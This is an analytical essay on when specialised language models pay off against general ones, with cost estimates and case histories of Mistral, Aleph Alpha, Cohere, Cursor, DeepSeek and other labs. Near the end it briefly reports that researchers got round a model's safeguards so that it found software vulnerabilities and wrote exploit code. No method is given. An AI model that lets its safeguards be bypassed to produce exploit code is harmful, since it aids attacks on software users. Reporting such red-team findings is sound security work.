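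Belcak and colleagues argue that an agent makes many calls to a model, and most of those calls are narrow. One call might be to choose a tool, another to fill in a form for that tool, and another to summarise the result. A model that does only one of these needs little knowledge beyond that task. They suggest recording an agent's calls, grouping similar ones and fine-tuning a small model on each group. They think 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough to fine-tune each model.

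Some of their evidence comes from other developers' measurements. In the best example, Salesforce found that its 8-billion-parameter model, xLAM-2-8B, scored higher than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on tests of tool use. Those were strong general models at the time, but they are now old.

Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could handle about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, all open-source agents. They did not test this by replacing the models. They also estimated that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 billion to 175 billion parameters.

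Together, those two estimates imply that if every call costs the same, moving 60% of calls to a model that is 20 times cheaper reduces the total bill to 40% + 60%/20 = 43% of what it was. Using a model that is 30 times cheaper only reduces it to 42%. The saving therefore depends mainly on how many calls the small model can handle reliably. Belcak and colleagues also discuss the objection that a central general model serving many customers can keep its chips busy, while a company's own small model may leave them idle for most of the day.

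*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), a paper from a chip start-up, presents specialised models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models share a design but have different weights for each job. The 4-billion-parameter agent did better than eight open models of similar size on a test of using tools while following a written policy. Another version, which screens prompts for safety, came within one point of the best open model for that task and flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

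Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured the models' accuracy, but their most striking speed claims are estimates for a chip that does not exist yet. They expect the chip to return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than the same model on an Nvidia B300. They think better-tuned software on the B300 would roughly halve the advantage. They compared the agent only with other small models, so a customer can't tell from the results whether it could replace a frontier model.

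### Specialists that general models overtook

Earlier attempts to beat general models with specialised knowledge often failed quickly. BloombergGPT is the best-known example. In March 2023, Wu, Irsoy and colleagues described how Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 569 billion tokens, roughly half of them from financial documents. Training took about 1.3 million GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks and roughly matched them on general ones.

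GPT-4 had come out two weeks before the BloombergGPT paper. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from companies' financial reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly without seeing any worked examples, while BloombergGPT had answered 43% correctly. GPT-4 had no special financial training, but it was much better at reasoning, which mattered more for this task than familiarity with financial news.

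BloombergGPT scored about 61 at picking out the names of people, companies and places in financial agreements, compared with about 57 for GPT-4. A simple statistical model trained only for that task scored about 83. Bloomberg's model may have been specialised at the wrong level, which left it too narrow to compete with GPT-4 at reasoning and too broad to beat a single-task model at labelling names.

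Medicine followed a similar course. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Six months later, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4 in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, without changing the model's weights.

GPT-4 scored 81.7% when asked each question plainly, and changing only the prompt raised its score. For each question, a program found similar ones in a training set and showed them to GPT-4 with reasoning that GPT-4 had written earlier. GPT-4 then answered the question five times, each time with the options in a different order, and its most common answer counted as final. This made each answer more expensive but required no training. In 2024, a follow-up study found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview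 scored about 96% without these techniques.

Some medical models may never have outperformed general ones. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared medically tuned models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each separately. When the models saw three examples before answering, the medical language models did better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2% and tied in the rest. Earlier studies had often used a prompt that suited the medical model, which made the medical training look more useful than it was.

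In these cases, general models had already learned from much of the same material, because medical textbooks and financial news are widely available. Extra training on such text gives a lab a small advantage that a better general model can easily overcome.

### More recent tests in medicine, law and finance

Newer specialised models in medicine have done better on cost than on accuracy. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma, released in 2025, scored 87.7% on MedQA. Google reported that this was within three points of DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, and that MedGemma cost about a tenth as much to run. The score was well below o1-preview's from the year before. A hospital might still prefer MedGemma because it can run on the hospital's own computers, but MedQA's exam questions are a limited guide to how useful it would be there.

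In law, the advantage seems to come mostly from access to good sources. In October 2025, Vals AI, which tests AI products, compared three legal research tools with ChatGPT. All four performed similarly overall, but the legal tools were better at citing authoritative sources. The legal tools are complete products with their own legal databases, so the comparison gives little indication of whether training a model on law helps.

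The strongest recent result in favour of specialising is the Bridgewater finance model described earlier. Unlike BloombergGPT, it learned mainly from the judgement of the firm's own investors, which general developers could not have collected themselves. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that their 4-billion-parameter financial model outperformed seven open models on nine of ten benchmarks, but they did not test it against the best general models.

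### Working out the break-even point

A specialised model doesn't have to be more accurate to be worth building. It can also pay for itself by doing the same work more cheaply, provided it does enough of that work before a general model catches up. The condition is:

monthly volume × saving per unit × months of advantage > cost of specialising

Composer 2 costs $22.50 less per million output tokens than Opus 4.6. At that saving, a lab that spends $10 million on specialising must produce about 440 billion output tokens to recover the money ($10 million ÷ $22.50 per million tokens). If a general model will catch up in six months, the lab must produce about 74 billion tokens a month. The table applies the same saving to some of the other training costs estimated so far.

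| Cost of specialising | Output tokens needed |
|---|---|
| $2,000, for Ai2's coding agent | 89 million |
| $308,000, for continued pretraining on a trillion tokens | 14 billion |
| $10 million | 440 billion |
| $28 million, the lower estimate for Composer 2 | 1.2 trillion |
| $97 million, the higher estimate for Composer 2 | 4.3 trillion |

A company that generates a billion tokens a month would save $22,500 a month, enough to recover the cost of the $2,000 model in three days. Recovering the cost of a $10 million model would take 37 years. Many organisations can therefore afford the cheap methods of specialising, but training on Composer's scale makes sense only for a company with very many users.

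Cost per task is a better basis for comparison than cost per token, because coding agents read much more than they write. Composer 2.5 used about 15,000 tokens per task on CursorBench. At its standard output price, these would cost less than four cents, but the average task cost 55 cents, so most of the cost must have come from reading.

The saving also depends on which general model the lab compares its own with. The right one is the cheapest that can do the job equally well, which may not be the best or the most famous. For Composer 2.5 in July 2026, the cheapest general model with at least the same CursorBench score was GPT-5.5 Extra High. The saving was $3.82 a task, so 2.6 million tasks would repay $10 million. For the older Composer 2, it was Kimi K2.7 Code. The saving was only $1.36 a task, so repaying $10 million would take 7.4 million tasks.

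Cursor had enough usage to recover a large investment. It had more than a million daily users in March 2026, according to The Decoder. If those users gave a specialised model a total of a million tasks a day, and each task saved $3.82, Cursor would recover $97 million in 25 days. But final training runs accounted for only about 10% to 23% of research spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If the same was true at Cursor, the full cost would be between about $120 million and $1 billion, and recovering it would take between one and nine months. Nine months is longer than Composer 2 stayed more accurate than open-weight models.

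These estimates assume that the saving stays the same, but it usually shrinks as general models become cheaper. Suppose the price of a general model as good as Opus 4.6 fell sixfold a year, the rate at which Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves. After t years the saving per million tokens would be:

$25 ÷ 6ᵗ − $2.50

The saving reaches zero after about 15 months. It averages only about $7.30 per million tokens over that time, so a lab with steady volume would need about 1.4 trillion tokens to recover $10 million, three times the simple estimate. Prices may not fall as fast as training costs, and the specialised model should also become cheaper to run, so the real figure is probably between the two estimates.

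A cheaper model can also be worse value if it fails more often. Fable 5 Max cost $17.47 more per task than Composer 2.5 on CursorBench and completed 9.7 more tasks in every hundred, if the scores are treated as success rates. Each extra success therefore cost about $180, or about two and a half hours' pay for an engineer on $150,000 a year. At that price, Fable 5 Max was worth the extra money for a task that would take the engineer a day, but not for one that would take half an hour. This assumes that the only harm from a failure is that the task isn't completed. If a failure also does damage or takes time to notice, the general model becomes worthwhile for shorter tasks too.

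### Which advantages last

Higher accuracy on widely available knowledge is the advantage most likely to disappear. Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling*, argues that an institution that matches the frontier will soon fall behind because the large developers keep releasing better models. Langiu does not measure this, and the argument concerns models for general reasoning. The records of Med-PaLM 2 and Composer 2 suggest that it also applies to specialised work, since their leads lasted from a few months to about half a year.

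A lab can keep its specialised model ahead of general ones for longer by training it again. Composer 2.5 came out two months after Composer 2 and regained most of the lost ground using the same base model. The lab's lasting asset is its tasks, tests and training software, which it can reuse on each new model. However, each round of training costs money, so the lab faces the same recurring expense as developers of general models, on a smaller scale.

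Specialised models have kept their price advantages longer than their accuracy advantages. General models had caught up with Composer 2's accuracy by July 2026, but they still cost several times as much per task. A specialised model can be smaller than an equally skilled general one, and its developer can train it to finish a task in fewer steps. Cursor, for example, penalised long answers during reinforcement learning, and the penalty rose most steeply on short tasks. General developers can use the same techniques and also sell small models, so a specialised model has a price advantage only if it is cheaper than those too.

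A small model's speed advantage also lasts, because the model needs less arithmetic for each token, however good large models become. Speed matters most when a person or another program is waiting for each answer, as with safety checks on a chatbot's replies, and much less for work that can run overnight.

Private data probably gives the most durable advantage, because the developer of a general model can't train on records it doesn't have. The advantage lasts longest if the data keeps growing. Cursor's Composer page describes using people's reactions to the model's work as a training signal and releasing improved versions several times a day. A rival without those users can't copy that, although Anthropic and OpenAI have plenty of users too. Private data protects less if a general model can read the relevant documents when it answers, because the customer can then supply them without training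 anything. Private data helps most with judgement or habits that nobody has written down clearly.

Organisations that must keep their data on site have fewer models to choose from. A hospital that can't send records to an outside company can't use closed models such as Fable 5, but it can run general open-weight models, so a specialised medical model still has to beat those. Langiu proposes a compromise in which a small local model removes private details and sends the rest of the request to a general model elsewhere. If that worked reliably, it would weaken the case for building a specialised model to protect privacy.

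A lab that specialises in a rare language may stay ahead of general models for years if it collects recordings or old newspapers that are not online. General developers have little commercial reason to collect this material because the language has few paying customers. If the text is already on the web, general models will learn from it anyway, and the lab's lead is likely to be short.

A good specialised model may still attract too little use to pay for itself. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that people prefer a single interface that does everything, so specialised models struggle to find users even when they are better in their field. They propose routers, programs that would send each request to the most suitable model. Several of the researchers work at Martian, which develops routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Cursor did not need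 a router because it already owned the program its customers used to write code.

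## What labs with smaller budgets built

If scarcity causes specialisation, labs that can't pay for a frontier model should turn to narrower ones and return to general models if they later get more money. The histories of Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Cursor and four Chinese labs are a rough test of this, because these labs started with different aims and very different budgets.

### Mistral

Former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 to build general language models. The company first responded to its modest budget by making these models more efficient. Mistral 7B, released that September, had about 7 billion parameters and outperformed a Meta model nearly twice its size in Mistral's own tests. Mixtral 8x7B, released three months later, used only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, which reduced the compute needed to run it.

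Mistral was fairly well funded by the standards of the time. It raised nearly €500 million in 2023, more than the $433 million that Anthropic spent on computing that year. The chip-equipment maker ASML led a further €1.7 billion round in September 2025. A year later, Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company.

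That €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) would have paid for roughly one month of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Mistral's budget had grown several times over but had still fallen far behind.

The gap in revenue is similar. *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in April, Mistral forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of 2026. Anthropic earned about 70 times that per month in the third quarter. At a gross margin of 50%, Mistral's forecast would leave about $480 million a year for research compute, salaries and everything else. In the earlier illustration, a lab training one 10²⁶ FLOP model a year would need roughly $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion for research compute alone. The new investment could cover the shortfall for a few years if Mistral spent it on nothing else.

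By late 2026, Mistral's general models included Mistral Medium 3.5, its flagship, and Mistral Small 4. It also sold Vibe, an agent that writes code and makes spreadsheets. Among its specialised models, OCR 4 extracts text from documents, Voxtral TTS turns text into speech, and Shieldstral protects other models from malicious prompts. Its Forge service lets companies train their own models. Deutscher describes it as covering the whole process, from generating synthetic data through pretraining to reinforcement learning.

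Mistral is also building its own computing power. Reuters reported in March 2026 that it had borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the site would match about 35,000 H100s. OpenAI was using about 50 times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

Mistral released Codestral, its first model for programming, in May 2024, after raising its first few hundred million euros, and most of its document and speech models came later. This timing weakens the scarcity argument, because if a lack of money had pushed Mistral to specialise, it should have made these models when it had the least.

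Customers' needs explain the order better. Mistral now has more than 125 large corporate clients, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. It argues that organisations no longer ask who has the most powerful model and instead want to know how to use AI without giving up control of it. Mistral benefits from this view because it doesn't have the most powerful model, but a manufacturer with confidential documents may well want a model that reads them accurately on its own computers.

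*The State of European AI* (2026), eualternative.eu's guide to European AI services, reports that Mistral will also host and sell access to other developers' models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. One pessimistic reading in the guide is that Europe's last contender has given up on the frontier and become a reseller of Chinese models, but the guide calls the idea that Mistral might stop training its own models speculation. Hosting can also help fund training, because it brings in money from chips that Mistral has to pay for anyway and requires no spending on model development.

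Mistral says it is still pursuing frontier research, which its announcement calls the "foundation underpinning its infrastructure, products and sovereignty". In *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*, Kobie (2026) reports chief executive Arthur Mensch as saying that the new round was meant to help train "bigger and faster models". A company raising money has good reason to sound ambitious, but Deutscher also reports that Mistral will spend the money on computing infrastructure for training. So far, its research has not put it at the frontier. According to the eualternative.eu guide, Medium 3.5 narrowed the gap in coding but remained behind the best models overall, including open-weight ones from China.

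### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, Germany, also set out to build large general models. In late 2023 it announced more than $500 million of investment from German industrial groups (Bergen, 2024, *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*). But Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, puts its total venture funding at only about $126 million. Much of the larger figure seems to have been research funding and promised orders, so Aleph Alpha probably had far less to spend on training than the announcement suggested.

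Within a year, Aleph Alpha had shifted to consulting and to Pharia AI, software that businesses and governments use to run AI models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, quoted in The Decoder, said that "just having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model" and that it didn't justify the investment.

Aleph Alpha could have trained another general model, but it didn't expect enough customers to choose it over the American ones to repay the cost. This reasoning is close to the entry condition for training a model. Of all the labs here, Aleph Alpha fits the scarcity argument best, but it first moved into software and consulting, which the simple version of the argument leaves out.

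In Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer says the company develops specialised language models for Europe. dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that the company released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, in October.

By then Aleph Alpha had agreed to merge with Cohere. The two companies announced the plan in April 2026, a few months after Andrulis had to step down as chief executive, and signed the agreement on 16 September. Deutscher reports that the combined company will use Cohere's name once regulators approve the deal. It will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and keep Heidelberg as a research centre. One stated purpose is to develop "next-generation frontier models", so Aleph Alpha may return to the work it gave up, as part of a larger company.

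### Cohere

Cohere started in Toronto in 2019. One of its founders, Aidan Gomez, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Cohere sold general models to businesses from early on, and by December 2024 it had raised more than $900 million. That month it told investors it would focus on tailoring models to customers and stop trying to improve them by making them larger.

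Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst attributed the decision to customer demand, saying in Reuters' *AI startup Cohere to prioritize customized over larger models in enterprise push* (2024) that customers "don't just need bigger models to be good at everything". Frosst also said that larger models didn't always give better results, a common view at a time when several labs seemed to be getting less improvement from each increase in size. Reuters added that customisation could reduce Cohere's need for computing power. Demand, technical doubts and cost all favoured customisation, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered most.

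In October 2026, Cohere completed the first part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion (about $5 billion). Dina (2026), in *'Frontier fatalism'*, reports a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* says the money should support Cohere's ambition to build frontier models. Cohere had renounced larger models when it had $900 million, but it aimed for the frontier once it could expect several times as much, as the scarcity argument predicts.

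The investors may have influenced that aim, though. They include the Canadian government, which agreed to put in up to $1.14 billion, and the German retailer Schwarz Group, which committed $600 million. Both want an alternative to American and Chinese AI companies. Gomez has made the same case to customers, warning that renting AI from foreign providers puts national security at risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). Cohere may have raised the money because it had already promised to build a frontier model.

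Cohere's products have hardly changed yet. The menu on its *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* page lists Command, its general language model, alongside separate models for search, speech recognition, translation and reading documents. The three models marked as new are all specialised. Cohere also builds custom models with clients. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* gives the example of Takane, a Japanese-language model that Fujitsu built on Cohere's platform.

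Cohere doesn't seem to be under immediate pressure to abandon specialised products. Dina reports that its annual recurring revenue grew more than 165% in the year to September and that it reached 300 customers. But OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so Cohere will probably need specialised products to help pay for any attempt to build frontier models.

### How Cursor became Grok Build

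Cursor began in 2022 as a programming tool that ran other companies' models, and only later trained its own. It was a large business by ordinary standards. Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts* reports $1 billion in annual recurring revenue and a valuation of $29.3 billion before the SpaceX deal.

kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026) argues that models such as Composer 2 could improve Cursor's profit margins, but that competing with the best general models would take billions of dollars of computing, if Cursor could get it at all.

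In April 2026, Cursor agreed to train models on SpaceX's computers, and SpaceX secured an option to buy the company. SpaceX exercised the option in June, two trading days after its own stock market debut. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts the price at $60 billion in shares and Cursor's annualised revenue at the time near $2.6 billion. Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, reported the completion of the deal on 15 August. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November but kept the software that gives the models tools and manages their work.

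The purchase allowed Cursor's researchers to attempt a much larger model. They are now working on it with SpaceX, training it from scratch with ten times as much total compute, according to Cursor. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the earlier figures for its base model imply about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. That would cost around $620 million at $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, or about $2.2 billion at 10% utilisation. The higher cost would have taken up most of a year's revenue for Cursor.

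Cursor started from Moonshot's base model when it was short of compute and began training a larger model from scratch when it had more. This is good evidence that scarcity affected how Cursor built its models, but weaker evidence that it affected how broad they would be, because Cursor's business is still programming and the company hasn't said whether the new model will be general. SpaceX also had general models of its own, and Cursor's researchers now work for a company with different aims.

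SpaceX also needed something from the deal because, according to kwokchain, its AI business had lost nearly all its research leaders since the merger with xAI. It had enough chips to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic, but it still paid $60 billion for a company with researchers, customers and a good coding model.

### European firms that started with narrow models

Some labs were specialised from the beginning. Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models, started in 2024 with $31 million. Its founders had spent years on image generation and helped create the method behind Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used open image models. They trained their FLUX models from scratch because a language model can't generate images from its knowledge of text alone.

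In December 2025 Black Forest Labs raised another $300 million, enough to train several small general language models. Its main release was still an image model, FLUX.2, which uses a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral to interpret the user's request and the company's own network to produce the picture. The founders' skills explain this choice better than a shortage of money does.

DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, launched its translator in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The cost of frontier language models therefore can't be why it chose translation, though it may help explain why the company has stayed in that field.

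### Chinese labs that stayed general

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are the strongest evidence against the argument that scarcity pushes labs to specialise. All four set out to build general models and kept building them on far smaller budgets than those of the leading American labs. Z.ai and MiniMax, for example, each disclosed spending less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on research compute. MiniMax also makes video and speech models, but these did not replace its general ones.

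Developers have published enough about three of these models to estimate their pretraining costs. The table uses the earlier rules for FLOPs and cost, assuming 35% utilisation and $2 an hour.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOPs | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 32 billion | about 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $9.3 million |
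| GLM-5, February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | $11 million |

Each of these runs used less than a tenth of California's compute threshold. All three models are mixtures of experts, which is one reason they took so little compute to train. GLM-5, for example, has 744 billion parameters but uses about one in nineteen for each token.

Later Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, which Cloutier and colleagues assessed, are larger and better. The labs that made them have responded to demand for particular skills, and Moonshot released a version of Kimi for programming, but they have built on their own general models.

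DeepSeek was short of chips. Its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had funded its research without outside investors. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but American restrictions on chip exports were. In response, DeepSeek redesigned its model and training software to get more out of each chip.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

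DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the model's final training run at $5.6 million, based on a price of $2 per chip-hour. In January 2025 that figure became famous as the price of a Chinese rival to ChatGPT.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on long documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
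| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for about two months. The pretraining cost is plausible, since the formula gives almost the same figure.

But the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. The small sum for the last stage is also slightly misleading, because it doesn't cover the development of another DeepSeek model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

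If DeepSeek's final training run used the same share of research compute as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the research compute behind V3 would have cost between about $25 million and $58 million in total. DeepSeek's wider spending was much higher. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though that figure depends on an outside guess about how many chips the company had.

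The figure also doesn't include R1, the reasoning model that prompted most of the excitement. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000 in chip time. Together, the two final runs cost less than $6 million. Many people compared that total with American companies' entire budgets instead of the cost of their final runs, which made the gap look far larger than it was.

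### How followers save on experiments

A lab that follows others can skip many of the experiments that failed. Suppose one idea in ten improves a large model and each test costs $16 million, the price of a 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example. Finding a successful idea then costs about $160 million on average. A lab that reads about it afterwards needs only one test to confirm that it works, saving $144 million.

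Chinese labs have saved on experiments by publishing detailed reports and borrowing from one another. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3, with more experts and fewer of the components that relate tokens to one another. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation needed to process long documents. Anyone can use these reports to make the same savings, and Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has a design much like DeepSeek-V3's.

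Knowing that a technique works helps other labs, even if the details aren't published. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoning model, but it didn't publish its training method. DeepSeek worked out its own and released R1 four months later.

Published reports leave out many details, such as how a lab selected its data or which settings made a training run fail. A lab that follows others' work must rediscover these details or hire someone who knows them. DeepSeek also did a good deal of original work, so following others does not fully explain its low costs.

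### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials say that Chinese labs also saved money by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

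Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common, and Ai2, for example, openly trained Olmo 3 on answers from Chinese models. The technique also isn't illegal in itself. The American complaint is about the fraudulent accounts and the lack of permission, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

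An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

Its importance probably varied between labs. The 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax are nearly six times as many as the examples Ai2 used to fine-tune the reasoning version of Olmo 3, enough to make a real difference. At the $50 per example assumed earlier, experts would have charged $650 million to write that many, more than four times what MiniMax spends on research compute in a year. Many of the exchanges were surely simpler than expert work, so the true saving would be smaller. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are only a fifteenth of Ai2's total, though they could be more useful than their number suggests if they were chosen carefully.

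Distillation on this scale could not have replaced pretraining. If exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, 16 million of them would contain 80 billion tokens, while Kimi K2.5 was trained on about 30 trillion. The Chinese labs still needed strong base models and people who knew how to build them.

Chinese models trail the American models they allegedly copied by some months, but this doesn't show whether copying explains their progress, since a lab with fewer chips would also be expected to trail. The evidence would be clearer if the Chinese models had stopped improving when American companies blocked the accounts, or had clearly overtaken the American models. If Washington is right, these labs built general models cheaply partly because richer labs had already paid for much of the work. That would still show that a lab with a small budget need not specialise, but this approach would depend on continued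 access to better models.

### Is Europe short of practice or of chips?

Mistral is going to host a Z.ai model, even though it raised far more money than Z.ai or MiniMax had disclosed spending on research compute. A shortage of money can't easily explain that decision. Anastasia Stasenko and Pierre-Carl Langlais, who run the small French lab Pleias, argue that Europe lacks something that money can't easily buy.

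In *EU AI*, Stasenko and Langlais (2026) describe frontier development as a continuous practice. A lab uses its existing models to select data, build practice environments and grade answers for the next ones. Some of these models are internal tools that never reach customers. Each round also teaches staff things that no one writes down, and this knowledge fades when the lab stops training. On this view, a European company can't skip a few generations and then catch up by buying many chips.

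They point out that Europe already has substantial public computing, which they credit with building most of the region's expertise in large-scale training. But Europe lacks a dense group of labs. They count about ten competitive labs each in the United States and China, and one or none in Europe. Where there are more labs, researchers can learn from former colleagues and change jobs without leaving the field, and suppliers of training data have more than one customer.

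Meta and SpaceX support part of this argument, because each had plenty of chips and still struggled to reach the frontier. Aleph Alpha does too, because the company would now have to rebuild a practice it gave up in 2024. But Mistral has trained models continuously since 2023, and Stasenko and Langlais themselves say it fell further behind over the past year, so continuous practice was evidently not enough. They could reply that one lab can't make up for the absence of others, which is reasonable but hard to test.

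Cursor is a more serious counterexample. It released its first agentic coding model less than six months before the SpaceX partnership, and within a year of that release it was helping to train a large model from scratch. A company with enough money and good researchers can apparently learn quickly, at least if someone else supplies the first base model. Pleias would benefit if European governments and companies accepted its founders' argument, since it is one of the few independent labs they could support.

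Customers may explain more of the difference between Europe and China than practice or money does. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese lab with a good general model has a large home market where it doesn't compete with them directly. German companies, however, could buy GPT-4 as easily as American ones could, so Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, had to offer them something other than a slightly worse model. Cohere and Mistral have likewise found customers who will accept a less capable model to get control over their data.

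### Which cases fit the argument

The table compares what each lab did when it had less money or compute with what it did when it had more.

| Lab | With less | With more | Fit with scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | Left general models, then built small specialised ones | Plans frontier models with Cohere | Good |
| Cursor | Specialised another lab's base model | Training a larger model from scratch | Good, but it has a new owner |
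| Cohere | Tailored its general models to customers | Aims for the frontier, while still releasing specialised models | Partial |
| Mistral | Built small general models | Built larger general models and added specialised ones | Weak |
| Black Forest Labs | Built image models | Built image models | Poor |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax | Built efficient general models | Built larger general models | Poor |

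A shortage of money or compute affected most of these labs, including the ones in the last row. It led DeepSeek to make its training more efficient and Mistral to start with small models. But Aleph Alpha and Cursor are the only labs whose move to specialised models is well explained by a shortage, and Cursor had never been a general lab.

Well-known labs are also an unrepresentative sample. Thousands of small companies fine-tune open models and never consider pretraining one, and many would probably say they couldn't afford to. These companies may be better examples than Mistral or DeepSeek of scarcity leading to specialisation. But most never aimed to build general models, and few will ever receive billions of dollars, so it is hard to know what they would have built with more money.

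## Dependence on base models controlled by others

A lab that builds on another developer's model avoids the cost of pretraining but gives up some control over its own product. The developer can withdraw or change the model, stop publishing new ones, raise its prices or start selling to the lab's customers. Governments can also intervene, as the United States did in June 2026.

### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

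On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

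The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Steptoe, another law firm, explains that nationality mattered because American export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export to their home country, even if they never leave the US. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

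The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed a commercial product while the capability that worried the government remained available in other models.

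On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline.

The shutdown affected many people who had nothing to do with the security concern. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that, according to a British member of parliament, hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to Fable. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing.

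Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government over the shutdown. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so it would have had a problem even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Legion calls the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That seems overstated, since the model had been on sale for only three days and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. A shutdown after a year, when customers had built more on the model, would do far more damage.

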